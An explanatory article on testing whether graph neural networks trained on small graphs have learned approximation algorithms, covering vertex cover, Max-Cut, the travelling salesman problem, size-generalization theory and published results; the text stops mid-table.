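# Testing on larger graphs whether a neural network has learned an approximation algorithm

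## What would it mean for a network to have learned an approximation algorithm?

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, together with edges joining some pairs of them. Road maps and friendship networks are graphs, and many practical questions about them are combinatorial optimisation problems. The task in such a problem is to find a selection that meets some condition and minimises or maximises some quantity, out of a finite but usually enormous number of possible selections. Researchers have trained neural networks to solve these problems, often on small graphs, where correct answers are quick to compute. Some of these networks also give good solutions on graphs dozens of times larger than any in their training. Whether this shows that a network has learned an algorithm, meaning a general procedure rather than patterns that only suit small graphs, depends on what an algorithm of this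 kind guarantees and how much of that guarantee a test can check.

### Vertex cover and a guarantee

Minimum vertex cover is a convenient example. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are streets and the vertices are corners, cameras at the corners in the cover can see every street. The problem is to find the smallest cover or, when the vertices have weights, the one with the lowest total weight. The size or total weight of the best cover is called OPT.

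Vertex cover is NP-hard. If it had a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the graph, then so would every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Cappart, Chételat and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Combinatorial Optimization and Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* that good software routinely solves many practical instances (particular inputs, here graphs) of NP-hard problems.

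An approximation algorithm is an efficient algorithm that may miss the optimum but is proven to return a solution within a stated factor of it on every instance. The approximation ratio of a solution is its value divided by the optimal value, OPT. For vertex cover, which asks for a minimum, the ratio is at least 1 and smaller is better. For problems that ask for a maximum, such as finding the largest set of vertices that all have edges to one another, the ratio is at most 1 and larger is better. A heuristic may do just as well in practice, but it has no proven guarantee.

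The simplest approximation algorithm for unweighted vertex cover repeatedly picks an edge with neither end in the cover and adds both ends, until no such edge remains. The result is a cover because the algorithm stops only when every edge has an end in it. It is also at most twice as large as the smallest cover. Suppose the algorithm picks *k* edges and so returns 2*k* vertices. Picking an edge rules out every edge that touches it, so no two picked edges share an end. (Such a set of edges is called a matching.) Any cover must contain at least one end of each picked edge, and these are *k* different vertices. So OPT is at least *k*, and 2*k* is at most twice OPT. The argument does not depend on the number of vertices or on how the graph was produced.

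Suppose the graph is the path A–B–C–D. If the algorithm picks A–B first, B–C is already covered but C–D is not, so it picks C–D as well and returns all four vertices. B and C alone cover all three edges, and no single vertex does, so OPT is 2. The approximation ratio is 4/2 = 2, the worst the guarantee allows. If the algorithm picks B–C first, it returns B and C, which is optimal. Comparing a network's output with the algorithm's therefore requires first fixing the order in which the algorithm picks edges.

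### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a network, given the same path, returns A, B and C, which is a valid cover with one vertex more than necessary. The reference algorithm is the known algorithm that the network is said to have learned. Suppose that it picked A–B first and returned four vertices. The network's ratio to reference is the cost of its solution divided by the cost of the reference algorithm's solution on the same instance, here 3/4 = 0.75. Its approximation ratio is 3/2 = 1.5. The network therefore used 25% fewer vertices than the reference algorithm, but 50% more than the smallest possible cover.

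The network's approximation ratio equals its ratio to reference times the reference algorithm's own approximation ratio on that instance, here 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If a network's ratio to reference is at most 1 on some graph, its solution for that graph is within the algorithm's guaranteed factor. But the ratio to reference does not give the distance from OPT unless one also knows how close the algorithm came to it. A ratio to reference of 0.95 is excellent where the algorithm came close to the optimum but mediocre where it was off by a factor of nearly 2.

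Published results often use the weaker measure, which compares the network's solution with the reference algorithm's rather than with the optimum. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) trained networks on a more elaborate, primal-dual form of the vertex cover algorithm and divided the total weight of the network's cover by that of the algorithm's. Networks trained on 16-vertex graphs had an average ratio of 0.957 on 1,024-vertex graphs. This comparison is practical because exact solutions take very long to compute on the large graphs where one wants to test, while the reference algorithm stays quick. But the algorithm's guarantee holds for every graph, and an average can be below 1 even when a few of the covers are poor.

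### How a message-passing network works

The usual type of network for such problems is the message-passing network. Each vertex holds a vector, a short list of numbers, which at the start might contain the vertex's weight, or simply a 1. The network then works in rounds. In each round every vertex computes a new vector from its own old one and those of its neighbours. Cappart and colleagues give a common form of the update, which in slightly different notation is

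$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(t-1)}\,W_1^{(t)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\,W_2^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of vertex *v* after round *t*, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $W_1^{(t)}$ and $W_2^{(t)}$ are tables of learned weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last round, a small readout function turns each vertex's vector into a decision, such as whether to put the vertex in the cover.

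Every vertex uses the same weights. The size of the weight tables depends on the length of the vectors, which the designer chooses, and not on the number of vertices. The network can also sum over any number of neighbours. So a network trained on graphs of 16 vertices will run unchanged on a graph of a million, though it may not perform well.

In a toy network, each vertex holds a single number, starting at 1. $W_1$ is 0, $W_2$ is 1, a constant of −1 is added inside σ, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, each vertex with at least one neighbour holds its number of neighbours minus one. If the readout takes every vertex with a positive value, the network returns every vertex that has at least two neighbours. On the path A–B–C–D the values are 0, 1, 1, 0, so the network returns B and C, which is optimal.

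Like every network of this design, the toy network also cannot distinguish vertices that start with the same number and sit in mirror-image positions. A and D therefore hold the same value after every round, as do B and C, so the network can return none, two or all four of the path's vertices but never three. To return A, B and C, as in the example above, it would need some difference between the two ends, such as different weights or random starting numbers. The 2-approximation has the same problem when it picks "any" edge out of several that look alike.

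The number of rounds is the depth of the network. After *k* rounds, a vertex's vector can depend only on vertices within *k* edges of it. Some designs fix the depth in advance, while others repeat the same round once for each step the reference algorithm would take, so the computation is longer on larger graphs.

Such a network could plausibly run an algorithm. The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths keeps, at each vertex, an estimate of the distance from a starting point. In each round, it adds the length of the connecting edge to each neighbour's estimate and keeps the smallest result if it improves on the current one. This is a message-passing round with a minimum in place of the sum. Researchers call this resemblance algorithmic alignment, and design networks whose parts match the steps of the algorithm they are to learn. Cappart and colleagues argue that a network with a manageable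 number of rounds is itself a polynomial-time procedure, so nobody should expect it to find optimal solutions to NP-hard problems on arbitrarily large graphs. A more reasonable goal is for its solutions to remain comparable to those of a good polynomial-time method as graphs grow, and an approximation algorithm is the natural candidate for that method.

### Three kinds of match

"The network has learned the algorithm" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

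*Output match* means that the network returns the same answers as the reference algorithm on the tested graphs. Very different procedures can match in this way. On the four-vertex path, the toy network counts neighbours and the 2-approximation that starts in the middle picks edges, but both return B and C. A network with a ratio to reference below 1 does not have an output match, at least on the graphs where it does better than the algorithm. This departure from the algorithm may be an improvement, and He and Vitercik intended it, adding optimal solutions for small graphs to the training signal.

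*Step match* is agreement on the intermediate values, for example on which vertices are in the cover after each pick. He and Vitercik define algorithmic reasoning this way, as modelling the whole sequence of states that an algorithm passes through. Step match is stricter because a network can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, encountered this in networks trained to run breadth-first search, which starts at one vertex and spreads outward by one edge per step. For each vertex, the network had to give the neighbour from which the search arrived. Their method of reading off that neighbour could get it right even when the network had the arrival time wrong, so they scored the timing separately.

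*Full equivalence* means agreement on every possible input. No finite test can establish it, because there are infinitely many graphs. In the same experiments, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 copies of one network to perform breadth-first search, with different random seeds, on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 vertices. Six of the copies later failed on long chains of densely connected clusters, with up to 1,024 vertices per graph. They were exact for some number of steps, then began to mark vertices as reached before the search could have reached them. Yet all six had reproduced every intermediate value on the 6,000 training graphs, and they also gave perfect answers on large, sparse mazes in which the search runs for about 400 steps. The failure is more worrying because breadth-first search is an exact algorithm and much easier to learn than anything for an NP-hard problem.

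A test on larger graphs can therefore support the claim that the network's outputs match the algorithm's on graphs like those tested, or that its steps match if the researchers also compare intermediate values. It can make full equivalence more plausible, but establishing it takes a proof about the trained weights or the training. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) contains a result of this general type for a few steps of Bellman–Ford. If the training loss on a specially built set of graphs falls below a certain threshold, the network is guaranteed to extrapolate to larger graphs.

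### Why researchers test on larger graphs

Testing on larger graphs makes sense because neither the instructions of the 2-approximation nor the proof of its guarantee depends on the size of the graph. If a network's weights implement those instructions, its covers should be within twice OPT on 16 vertices and on 16,000. The network may instead have learned a fitted rule, which works on graphs like the training ones but has no guarantee elsewhere, so it may fail on larger graphs.

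The toy network's rule returns a valid cover on any connected graph with three or more vertices, and an optimal one on the four-vertex path. But its approximation ratio grows with *k* on a graph where two hubs are each joined to the same *k* other vertices, with *k* at least 2. The two hubs alone are an optimal cover, yet the rule takes all *k* + 2 vertices because each has at least two neighbours. Its ratio is 6 when *k* = 10 and 501 when *k* = 1,000. The 2-approximation returns four vertices however large *k* is, so testing on a large graph of this kind would show that the network had learned a different rule.

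Testing on larger graphs does not always expose a rule that lacks a guarantee. On a star, which is a single hub joined to any number of other vertices, the toy rule takes only the hub and is optimal at every size, while the 2-approximation returns two vertices. Someone who tested only on stars, however large, would rank the toy rule above the algorithm that has a guarantee. A clear failure on larger graphs rules out full equivalence. Success is what full equivalence predicts, but it counts as evidence only to the extent that a fitted rule would probably have failed on the same graphs.

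Trained networks fail on larger graphs often enough that success there is some evidence of a learned algorithm. Cappart and colleagues observe that adding vertices to the test graphs is often enough to destroy most of a trained network's predictive power. *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of benchmarks with 21 datasets for seven classic graph algorithms, uses test graphs that are larger than the training graphs and also come from a different distribution. The baseline networks performed strongly but extrapolated imperfectly. Size generalization, which means keeping solution quality on graphs larger than any in training, is distinct from family shift, which means testing on graphs that a different process produced, whether or not they are larger. Going from stars to the two-hub graphs is an example of family shift.

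This leaves two questions. How much does success on larger graphs show about the procedure that a network's weights carry out? And if a network matches an approximation algorithm, in its answers or step by step, does it also have the algorithm's worst-case guarantee? He and Vitercik prove that some setting of their network's weights copies the primal-dual algorithm exactly and so has its guarantee, but training may not find that setting.

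## Why can a rule fitted to small graphs also succeed on larger ones?

A rule fitted to small graphs can pass a test on larger ones for several reasons. The larger graphs may consist of the same small neighbourhoods as the training graphs. They may be random graphs on which almost any answer is close to the best one. Or they may be easy enough for a crude method to solve.

### Large graphs made of familiar neighbourhoods

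Each round carries information across only one edge, so a network of fixed depth processes only a small neighbourhood around each vertex, even in a large graph. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) worked out exactly what such a network can detect in a neighbourhood after *d* rounds, which they call the *d*-pattern. A vertex's 0-pattern is its starting label. Its *d*-pattern consists of its own (*d*−1)-pattern and the number of its neighbours with each (*d*−1)-pattern. If all vertices start with the same label, the 1-pattern is just the vertex's number of neighbours, or degree, and the 2-pattern adds the degrees of those neighbours.

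Paths have very few patterns. A path of five vertices has three 2-patterns: those of the two ends, of the vertices next to the ends, and of the middle vertex, whose neighbours both have degree 2. A path of a million vertices has the same three. A network with *d* rounds must give the same output to any two vertices with the same *d*-pattern, so a two-round network's output on the short path determines its output on the long one, and testing it on the long path adds no information.

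If the larger graphs do contain new patterns, the training graphs do little to determine how the network will behave on them. Yehudai and colleagues prove that for any finite set of *d*-patterns, and any choice of an output for each, some network with two extra layers produces exactly those outputs. Their main theorem follows from this. Suppose that some network with *d* rounds solves a task on both the small and the large graphs, and that every large graph has at least one vertex whose *d*-pattern never occurs in the small ones. Then another network, at most three layers deeper, is perfect on the small graphs and has an arbitrarily large error on every large one. A second theorem covers decisions about single vertices, such as whether to put a vertex in the cover. If some set of patterns accounts for under 1% of the vertices in the training graphs but 90% of those in the test graphs, then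 some network is wrong on under 1% of the training vertices and 90% of the test vertices.

These theorems show that bad weights exist but leave open whether training finds them, so Yehudai and colleagues also ran experiments. They used random graphs in which each pair of vertices has an edge with the same probability *p*, independently of the other pairs. The training graphs had 40 to 50 vertices and *p* = 0.3. The test graphs had 100 vertices and either *p* = 0.3, which roughly doubles the average degree, or *p* = 0.15, which keeps it about the same. One task was to count the edges, which even a one-round network can do correctly at every size. Three-layer networks learned the task on the small graphs. Their results on the large graphs varied a great deal between runs, but the average loss was 1.8 million with *p* = 0.3 and only 5.1 with *p* = 0.15. If these losses are squared errors, the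 networks were typically wrong by about 1,300 edges out of 1,500 in the denser graphs and by about two out of 740 in the sparser ones.

The number of vertices was not itself the obstacle, since networks trained on graphs of 190 to 200 vertices did worse on 50-vertex graphs than networks trained on 90 to 100 vertices did. Matching the degrees was also not enough for every task. On predicting the size of the largest clique (a set of vertices with an edge between every pair), keeping the average degree the same cut a three-layer network's loss from 2,325 to 119, which is still poor.

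Yehudai and colleagues use all this to explain failure, but one of their examples also shows how a wrong rule can succeed. Suppose a simple network counts edges by computing α*n* + β*m*, where *n* is the number of vertices, *m* is the number of edges, and training sets α and β. The correct setting is α = 0 and β = 1. If every training graph has an average degree of 4, however, then *m* = 2*n*, and any setting with α + 2β = 2 gives the right count on all of them. One such setting is α = 2 and β = 0, which doubles the number of vertices and ignores the edges. This rule is exact even on a graph with a billion vertices if the average degree is still 4, but it gives half the correct answer if the average degree is 8. Yehudai and colleagues show that standard training with small steps from a random start ends at one of the wrong settings with probability 1. Training on graphs of many sizes does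 not help unless the average degree varies too.

### Sparse and dense random graphs

Random graphs with a constant average degree are a popular choice for testing on larger sizes, but a rule fitted to the neighbourhoods in small graphs of this kind can also succeed on large ones. As such a graph grows, the share of vertices whose neighbourhood has any given shape approaches a fixed value. With an average degree of 4, for example, about 9% of vertices have fewer than two neighbours, whether the graph has a thousand vertices or a million.

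The toy network from the previous section, which takes every vertex with at least two neighbours, therefore takes about 91% of the vertices whether the graph has a thousand vertices or a million. It misses a few isolated edges, fewer than one per thousand vertices, and adding one end of each completes the cover. The smallest cover also approaches a fixed share of the vertices as the graph grows, so the rule's approximation ratio hardly changes between the two sizes, even though it grows without limit on the two-hub graphs. Any fixed local rule, good or bad, should have a nearly constant ratio on sparse random graphs as they grow.

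Size generalization also depends on how local the task is. *GraphUniverse* (2025), a generator of synthetic graphs, includes a test in which networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 vertices were run on graphs of up to 700. Performance fell by only about 2% when the task was to assign each vertex to its community, which its surroundings largely reveal. When the task was to count the triangles in the whole graph, a standard message-passing network that had done well on small graphs failed on large ones.

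Overlap in local patterns only partly explains success on larger graphs. Yehudai and colleagues also trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested on the largest tenth. In the Deezer social network data, the common patterns of small and large graphs were almost entirely different, and accuracy fell from 57% on small graphs to 41% on large ones. But accuracy also fell from 76% to 66% on NCI1, a set of molecules whose small and large graphs have similar patterns. One of the two classes in NCI1 makes up 62% of the small graphs and 19% of the large ones. A network can therefore fail on larger graphs because the proportions of the correct answers change, even when the local patterns are similar.

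There is also a large theoretical literature on when a network's performance carries over between graph sizes. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) summarises it, and still lists changed neighbourhoods among the causes of failure. Much of this theory treats small and large graphs as approximations of the same limiting object. Performance then carries over because the graphs are similar, whether or not the network is running a recognisable algorithm.

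On some problems, a method that has learned nothing can still do well on dense random graphs, which limits their value as a test, even though large ones contain essentially no patterns familiar from small ones. With *p* = 1/2, a typical vertex has about 50 neighbours in a 100-vertex graph and about 5,000 in a 10,000-vertex graph.

### Random graphs on which guessing improves with size

The Max-Cut problem asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups that maximises the number of edges between the groups. Suppose a coin toss assigns each vertex to a group. The two ends of an edge land in different groups half the time, so the split cuts half of the edges on average. This holds for every graph, and no split can cut more than all the edges, so coin tossing has an expected approximation ratio of at least 1/2. No higher ratio can be guaranteed, because in a graph of any size whose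 vertices fall into two groups with edges only between them, the best split cuts every edge while coin tossing still cuts half on average.

Dense random graphs are far kinder. With *p* = 1/2 there are about *n*²/4 edges, so a random split cuts about *n*²/8. For a typical split into equal groups, the number of cut edges differs from half of the total by an amount of order *n*. The best of the roughly 2ⁿ possible splits does better by a further factor of about √*n*, so it exceeds half by an amount of order *n*^1.5. Zdeborová and Boettcher (2009), in *Conjecture on the maximum cut and bisection width in random regular graphs*, give a formula from statistical physics that supplies the constant, which is about 0.191 when *p* = 1/2. The physicists' derivation was not rigorous, but Chen, Shi and Trevisan (2020), in *Cut Sparsification of the Clique Beyond the Ramanujan Bound*, explain how one can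 prove the result. Up to errors of smaller order than *n*^1.5, the problem is the same as finding the optimum of a standard physical model, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, for which a proof exists. The approximation ratio of a random split is therefore about

$$\frac{n^2/8}{n^2/8 + 0.191\,n^{3/2}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 1.53/\sqrt{n}}$$

| Vertices | Edges cut by a random split | Edges cut by the best split | Approximation ratio |
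|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,240 | 1,430 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 124,900 | 130,900 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 12.50 million | 12.69 million | 0.985 |

A network that had learned nothing and split the vertices at random would appear to improve steadily as the graphs grew. It would even seem to beat the Goemans–Williamson algorithm for Max-Cut, which guarantees an expected ratio of about 0.878 on every graph, because random splitting passes that figure at around 120 vertices on these random graphs.

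The improvement comes from the growing degree, not from the number of vertices. Dembo, Montanari and Sen (2015), in *Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs*, proved that if the average degree is a constant γ, the best cut of a large random graph has about *n*(γ/4 + 0.763√(γ/4)) edges, with an error that is small compared with *n*√γ. A random split cuts about *n*γ/4, so its ratio is roughly 1/(1 + 1.53/√γ), in which *n* does not appear. At an average degree of 20 it is about 0.75 at every size. (Their theorem applies only to sparse graphs. Substituting γ = *n*/2 gives the right order, *n*^1.5, but a constant that is too large by a factor of √2.)

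One can correct for this by measuring only the improvement over a random split. Yao, Bandeira and Villar (2019), in *Experimental performance of graph neural networks on random instances of max-cut*, did so for random graphs in which every vertex has the same degree *d*. If the cut has *z* edges, their score is

$$P = \frac{z/n - d/4}{\sqrt{d/4}}$$

A random split scores about 0 and the best possible cut about 0.763, at least when *n* and *d* are large. By this measure, their networks were comparable to the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, so they had clearly learned something, but a local search heuristic called extremal optimization consistently beat both. For graphs with *p* = 1/2, the equivalent score is the number of cut edges minus half of all edges, divided by *n*^1.5. A random split then scores 0 at 100 vertices and at 10,000, and the best cut about 0.191.

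### Outputs that stop depending on the graph

On large random graphs, some networks behave much like a coin. In *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks*, Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues (2024) studied networks in which each vertex takes an average, possibly weighted, of its neighbours' vectors, and a final average over all vertices gives one output for the whole graph. They assumed that each vertex starts with random numbers, drawn independently of the graph and within fixed bounds. They proved that as the graphs grow, the output of any such network approaches a constant, meaning that for any tolerance there is a size beyond which nearly every graph gets the same output to within that tolerance.

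The result covers several kinds of random graph, including dense graphs, sparse graphs with a constant average degree, graphs with communities, and graphs that grow by attaching new vertices preferentially to those that already have many neighbours. In experiments with randomly initialised three-layer networks, the outputs converged on graphs of up to 10,000 vertices. They also converged, more slowly, on real geographic graphs of up to 90,000 vertices.

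On random graphs, the correct answer often approaches a constant as the graph grows, so a network that ignores its input can become more accurate on larger graphs. Suppose the task is to predict the largest share of edges that a split can cut. For *p* = 1/2, this share is about 0.576 at 100 vertices and 0.508 at 10,000. A network that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.076 on the small graphs and 0.008 on the large ones, so its error shrinks by a factor of about ten.

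A similar problem affects decisions about individual vertices. Adam-Day and colleagues prove that, as the denser kinds of random graph grow, the network's output for most vertices comes to depend only on the vertex's starting numbers, not on the edges. If those numbers are random and the network uses the output to divide the vertices into two groups of about equal size, the division is close to a random split, and its Max-Cut ratio tends towards 1. The restriction is weaker on sparse graphs, because the output can still depend on the shape of the neighbourhood.

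The theorem does not apply to every message-passing network. If vertices add up their neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, as in the update in the previous section, the outputs can grow with the graph instead of converging. The proof also does not cover networks whose starting numbers carry information about the graph. But averaging and attention are common designs, and the scores of networks that use them may stay steady as random graphs grow almost entirely because of the law of large numbers.

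### Test instances that are easy

Test instances can also be easier than the problem they are supposed to represent. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) argue in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that this is unavoidable whenever researchers generate labelled examples of an NP-hard problem efficiently. Their argument concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most *k* vertices. If the answer is yes, the cover itself is a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If the answer is no, nobody knows of a short proof that works in general. NP is the class of questions whose yes answers always have such proofs, and coNP is the class whose no answers do. Yehuda and colleagues assume that the two classes differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

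Suppose a polynomial-time program uses random bits to produce an instance together with its correct label. Those bits are a short proof of the label, whether it is yes or no, because anyone can check it by rerunning the program with them. The question restricted to instances the program can produce therefore belongs to both NP and coNP. If this restricted question were still NP-hard, NP and coNP would be equal, contrary to the assumption. The generated task is therefore strictly easier than the original one. It also follows that no efficient program can produce every instance with its label.

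In vertex cover, for example, one can make large test graphs with a known OPT by starting with *k* separate edges, marking one end of each, and adding any number of edges that each touch a marked vertex. The marked vertices are a cover, and any cover needs a vertex from each of the *k* separate edges, so OPT is exactly *k*. But a fast algorithm can find a smallest cover on such graphs. It finds a largest matching in polynomial time, then chooses one end of each matched edge so that every edge in the graph has a chosen end. This second step is a case of 2-satisfiability, which also has a fast exact algorithm. A network could therefore be nearly optimal on these graphs at any size without being good at vertex cover in general.

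Networks can learn patterns specific to the procedure that generated their training data, which are of little use elsewhere. This happened to networks that Yehuda and colleagues trained to decide whether the results of one database query always contain those of another. They labelled a small set of query pairs with a theorem prover, then turned each pair into 100 with changes that preserve the label. Their networks, which were recurrent rather than message-passing, reached 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new pairs from the same procedure. Accuracy was much lower on a balanced set of longer queries that the theorem prover had labelled directly. It was also lower on the complete set of about 537 million pairs of very short queries, where always answering "no" would have been right more than 90% of the time.

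Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. "Easier" here means no longer NP-hard, and such a task may still be very difficult. The argument does not apply to labels from an exact solver, because the solver may take exponential time, or to training without labels, as in the Max-Cut experiments of Yao and colleagues. The problem is therefore more serious for testing than for training, since exact solvers can label the small training graphs but are usually too slow for the large test graphs. Researchers then have to test on either graphs with a built-in answer, to which the argument applies, or unlabelled random graphs.

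Unlabelled random instances can be easy too. In the K-satisfiability problem, or K-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of constraints, each involving K variables. Random instances with few constraints per variable have many solutions and are easy to solve. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) estimated a threshold number of constraints per variable for several methods. As instances grow, a method's chance of success approaches 1 below its threshold and 0 above it. For 3-SAT, where solutions typically exist up to about 4.27 constraints per variable, the threshold was about 4.1 for a neural network called QuerySAT and 4.2 for the best classical heuristic. For 4-SAT, the thresholds were 9.1 and 9.8. QuerySAT should therefore solve nearly all large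 random 3-SAT instances with 3.5 constraints per variable, but so should any of the classical heuristics.

The same issue arose in a dispute about a neural network for Max-Cut and related problems. *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports results on sparse random graphs with up to a million vertices. The method trains a new network on each graph, so these results don't test generalization to larger graphs, but the graphs are typical of such tests. Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, found that the Max-Cut results were barely better than plain gradient descent and worse than a greedy algorithm, which builds a solution one step at a time and never revises it. *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022) reports that a greedy algorithm also did better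 at finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them.

In *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2023), the network's developers answered that it is not surprising that greedy algorithms do well on large instances of this kind, because these instances are sparse. They added that their networks had beaten greedy algorithms on dense instances. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but if even a greedy algorithm can be expected to do well on large sparse random graphs, a network's success on them is weak evidence that it has learned anything more sophisticated.

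## How have trained networks fared on larger and different graphs?

The best-known early results come from *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (Dai, Khalil and colleagues, 2017). Its message-passing network builds a solution greedily by scoring every vertex not yet chosen, adding the one with the highest score, and then scoring the rest again. The network learned by trial and error, without correct answers or an algorithm to copy, and its reward at each step was the change in the solution's value.

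### Early results, good and bad

Dai and colleagues trained the network on graphs of 50 to 100 vertices and tested it on graphs of up to 1,200. On preferential-attachment graphs, in which new vertices tend to link to those that already have many neighbours, the average approximation ratio for vertex cover rose only from 1.003 at the training size to 1.006 at the largest. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, it rose from 1.07 to 1.11. The Max-Cut ratio improved from 0.985 to 0.996. But for OPT they used the best solution that a commercial solver found within an hour, and they point out that the solver's solutions get worse on larger graphs. The ratios may therefore look stable partly because the network's results on larger graphs were compared with worse solutions.

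The network was also trained on random fragments of a real graph of 960 news sites and blogs, then tested on the whole graph. The smallest vertex cover has 473 vertices. The network found one with 474, while the simple 2-approximation returned one with 666.

The appendix contains worse results. Set cover is the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. A network trained on graphs of 15 to 20 vertices had a ratio of 1.006 at that size and 3.06 on graphs of 1,000 to 1,200 vertices. On slightly denser set-cover graphs, a network trained on 100 to 200 vertices had a ratio of 1.07 at 500 to 600 vertices and 2.51 at 1,000 to 1,200, so tests that stopped at 600 vertices would have missed the failure.

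For vertex cover on random graphs with edge probability 0.15, the ratio of a network trained on 15 to 20 vertices rose to 1.094 at 50 to 100 vertices, then fell to 1.011 at 1,000 to 1,200. The fall probably reflects the graphs rather than a better rule. By a standard estimate, the largest set of vertices without any edges between them has only about 50 members in such a graph with 1,100 vertices. Every cover must therefore include at least about 1,050 vertices, and taking all 1,100 gives a ratio of just 1.05. At 75 vertices, taking every vertex gives a ratio of nearly 1.5, so a bad rule can score much worse there.

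Dai and colleagues tested five networks, each trained on graphs of a different size, on Max-Cut. The test graphs were the same kind of random graph, with random edge weights and 1,100 vertices. Converted to approximation ratios, the networks' results were 0.95, 0.89, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83. Adapting the previous section's coin-toss calculation to these graphs gives a random split a ratio of about 0.89. Four of the five networks therefore did no better than tossing coins, including the two trained on the largest graphs.

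### The travelling salesman problem

Generalizing to larger instances has been harder for the travelling salesman problem. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on instances with 20 to 50 cities and tested them on 200. It also trained the same design directly on 200 cities, using 12.8 million instances and about 500 hours of computation. The networks trained on small instances did better on 200 cities than the one trained at that size, so what they had learned did carry over. But all of them did worse than furthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly inserts the city farthest from the current tour.

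A network can therefore generalize across graph sizes and still produce poor solutions. Joshi and colleagues argue that the common practice of testing at one small, fixed size hides how badly many networks generalize.

*On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) compared networks trained to imitate optimal tours with networks trained by trial and error. Both came close to the optimum at a fixed size, but the networks trained by trial and error generalized better to larger instances.

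### Independent set and the greedy algorithm

An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest one in a graph. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi compared a greedy algorithm with the physics-inspired network from the previous section, which trains from scratch on each graph. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly adds a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, then deletes that vertex and its neighbours from the graph.

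The test graphs were random, and all vertices in a graph had the same degree, either 3 or 5. At degree 5, the greedy algorithm found sets about 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million vertices, it was also more than 10,000 times faster.

The network's developers, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, wrote a *Reply to* this paper. They used a different type of message-passing layer and raised the penalty for choosing two adjacent vertices. At degree 3, the new version reached 0.947 of a proven upper bound on OPT, matching the greedy algorithm, but at degree 5 it still did slightly worse. After they also replaced a slow final check, the network's running time grew more slowly with graph size than the greedy algorithm's.

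The reply rebuts the claim that such networks must do worse than the greedy algorithm on these graphs, but the networks are still not competitive with the best methods. On the same scale, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cite 0.984 for simulated annealing, a standard random search, on graphs of degree 3. Physicists' calculations put the true optimum for those graphs at about 0.990.

### Training on the steps of an algorithm

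None of these networks had a particular algorithm to learn. He and Vitercik gave theirs one, the primal-dual algorithm. In its vertex cover form, each vertex starts with a remaining weight equal to its own weight, and each round has three steps:

1. For each uncovered edge, divide the remaining weight of each end by that vertex's number of uncovered edges. The smaller of the two results is the edge's charge.
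2. Subtract from each vertex's remaining weight the charges of all its uncovered edges.
3. Add to the cover every vertex whose remaining weight has run out, and drop its edges.

For vertex cover and set cover, He and Vitercik used a faster variant in which a vertex joins the cover as soon as its remaining weight falls to a small fraction ε of the original. This raises the guaranteed factor for vertex cover from 2 to 2/(1 − ε).

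On the path A–B–C–D with all weights equal to 1, B and C each have two uncovered edges, so every edge gets a charge of 1/2. This leaves A and D with weight 1/2 each and B and C with weight 0, so B and C are added to the cover. The algorithm stops after one round with an optimal answer.

He and Vitercik represent both vertices and edges as nodes of a new graph, linking each edge-node to the edge's two ends. In one step, their network passes messages from vertices to edges and keeps the minimum, then passes messages back and adds them up. These operations mirror steps 1 and 2, so some setting of the weights can copy the algorithm exactly. The network repeats this step until it has a valid cover. If it runs out of steps first, a greedy rule adds vertices until the cover is complete. However, in a separate test on graphs of 500 to 750 vertices, the network left no edges uncovered.

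The same design handles set cover and hitting set. The task in hitting set is to choose a set of elements with the smallest total weight such that every given subset contains at least one of them. Vertex cover is the special case in which each subset is the two endpoints of an edge.

Training uses two signals. At every step, the network has to predict the algorithm's charges, the remaining weights and the vertices chosen. Half of the time it receives the algorithm's true values as input for the next step, and otherwise its own predictions, so that it learns to continue from its own small errors. After the last step, it is also scored against an optimal solution from an exact solver, which takes little computation for 16 vertices. The two signals conflict wherever the algorithm's answer is not optimal, so the full version of the network is trained only partly to copy the algorithm.

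### What the ratios on larger graphs show

For each problem, He and Vitercik trained the networks on 1,000 preferential-attachment graphs with 16 vertices and random weights. They tested on 100 graphs of each size and repeated this with ten random seeds. The table gives the average ratio to reference for four types of network. GIN is a standard message-passing network that learned only from optimal answers.

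| Problem and network | 16 vertices | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
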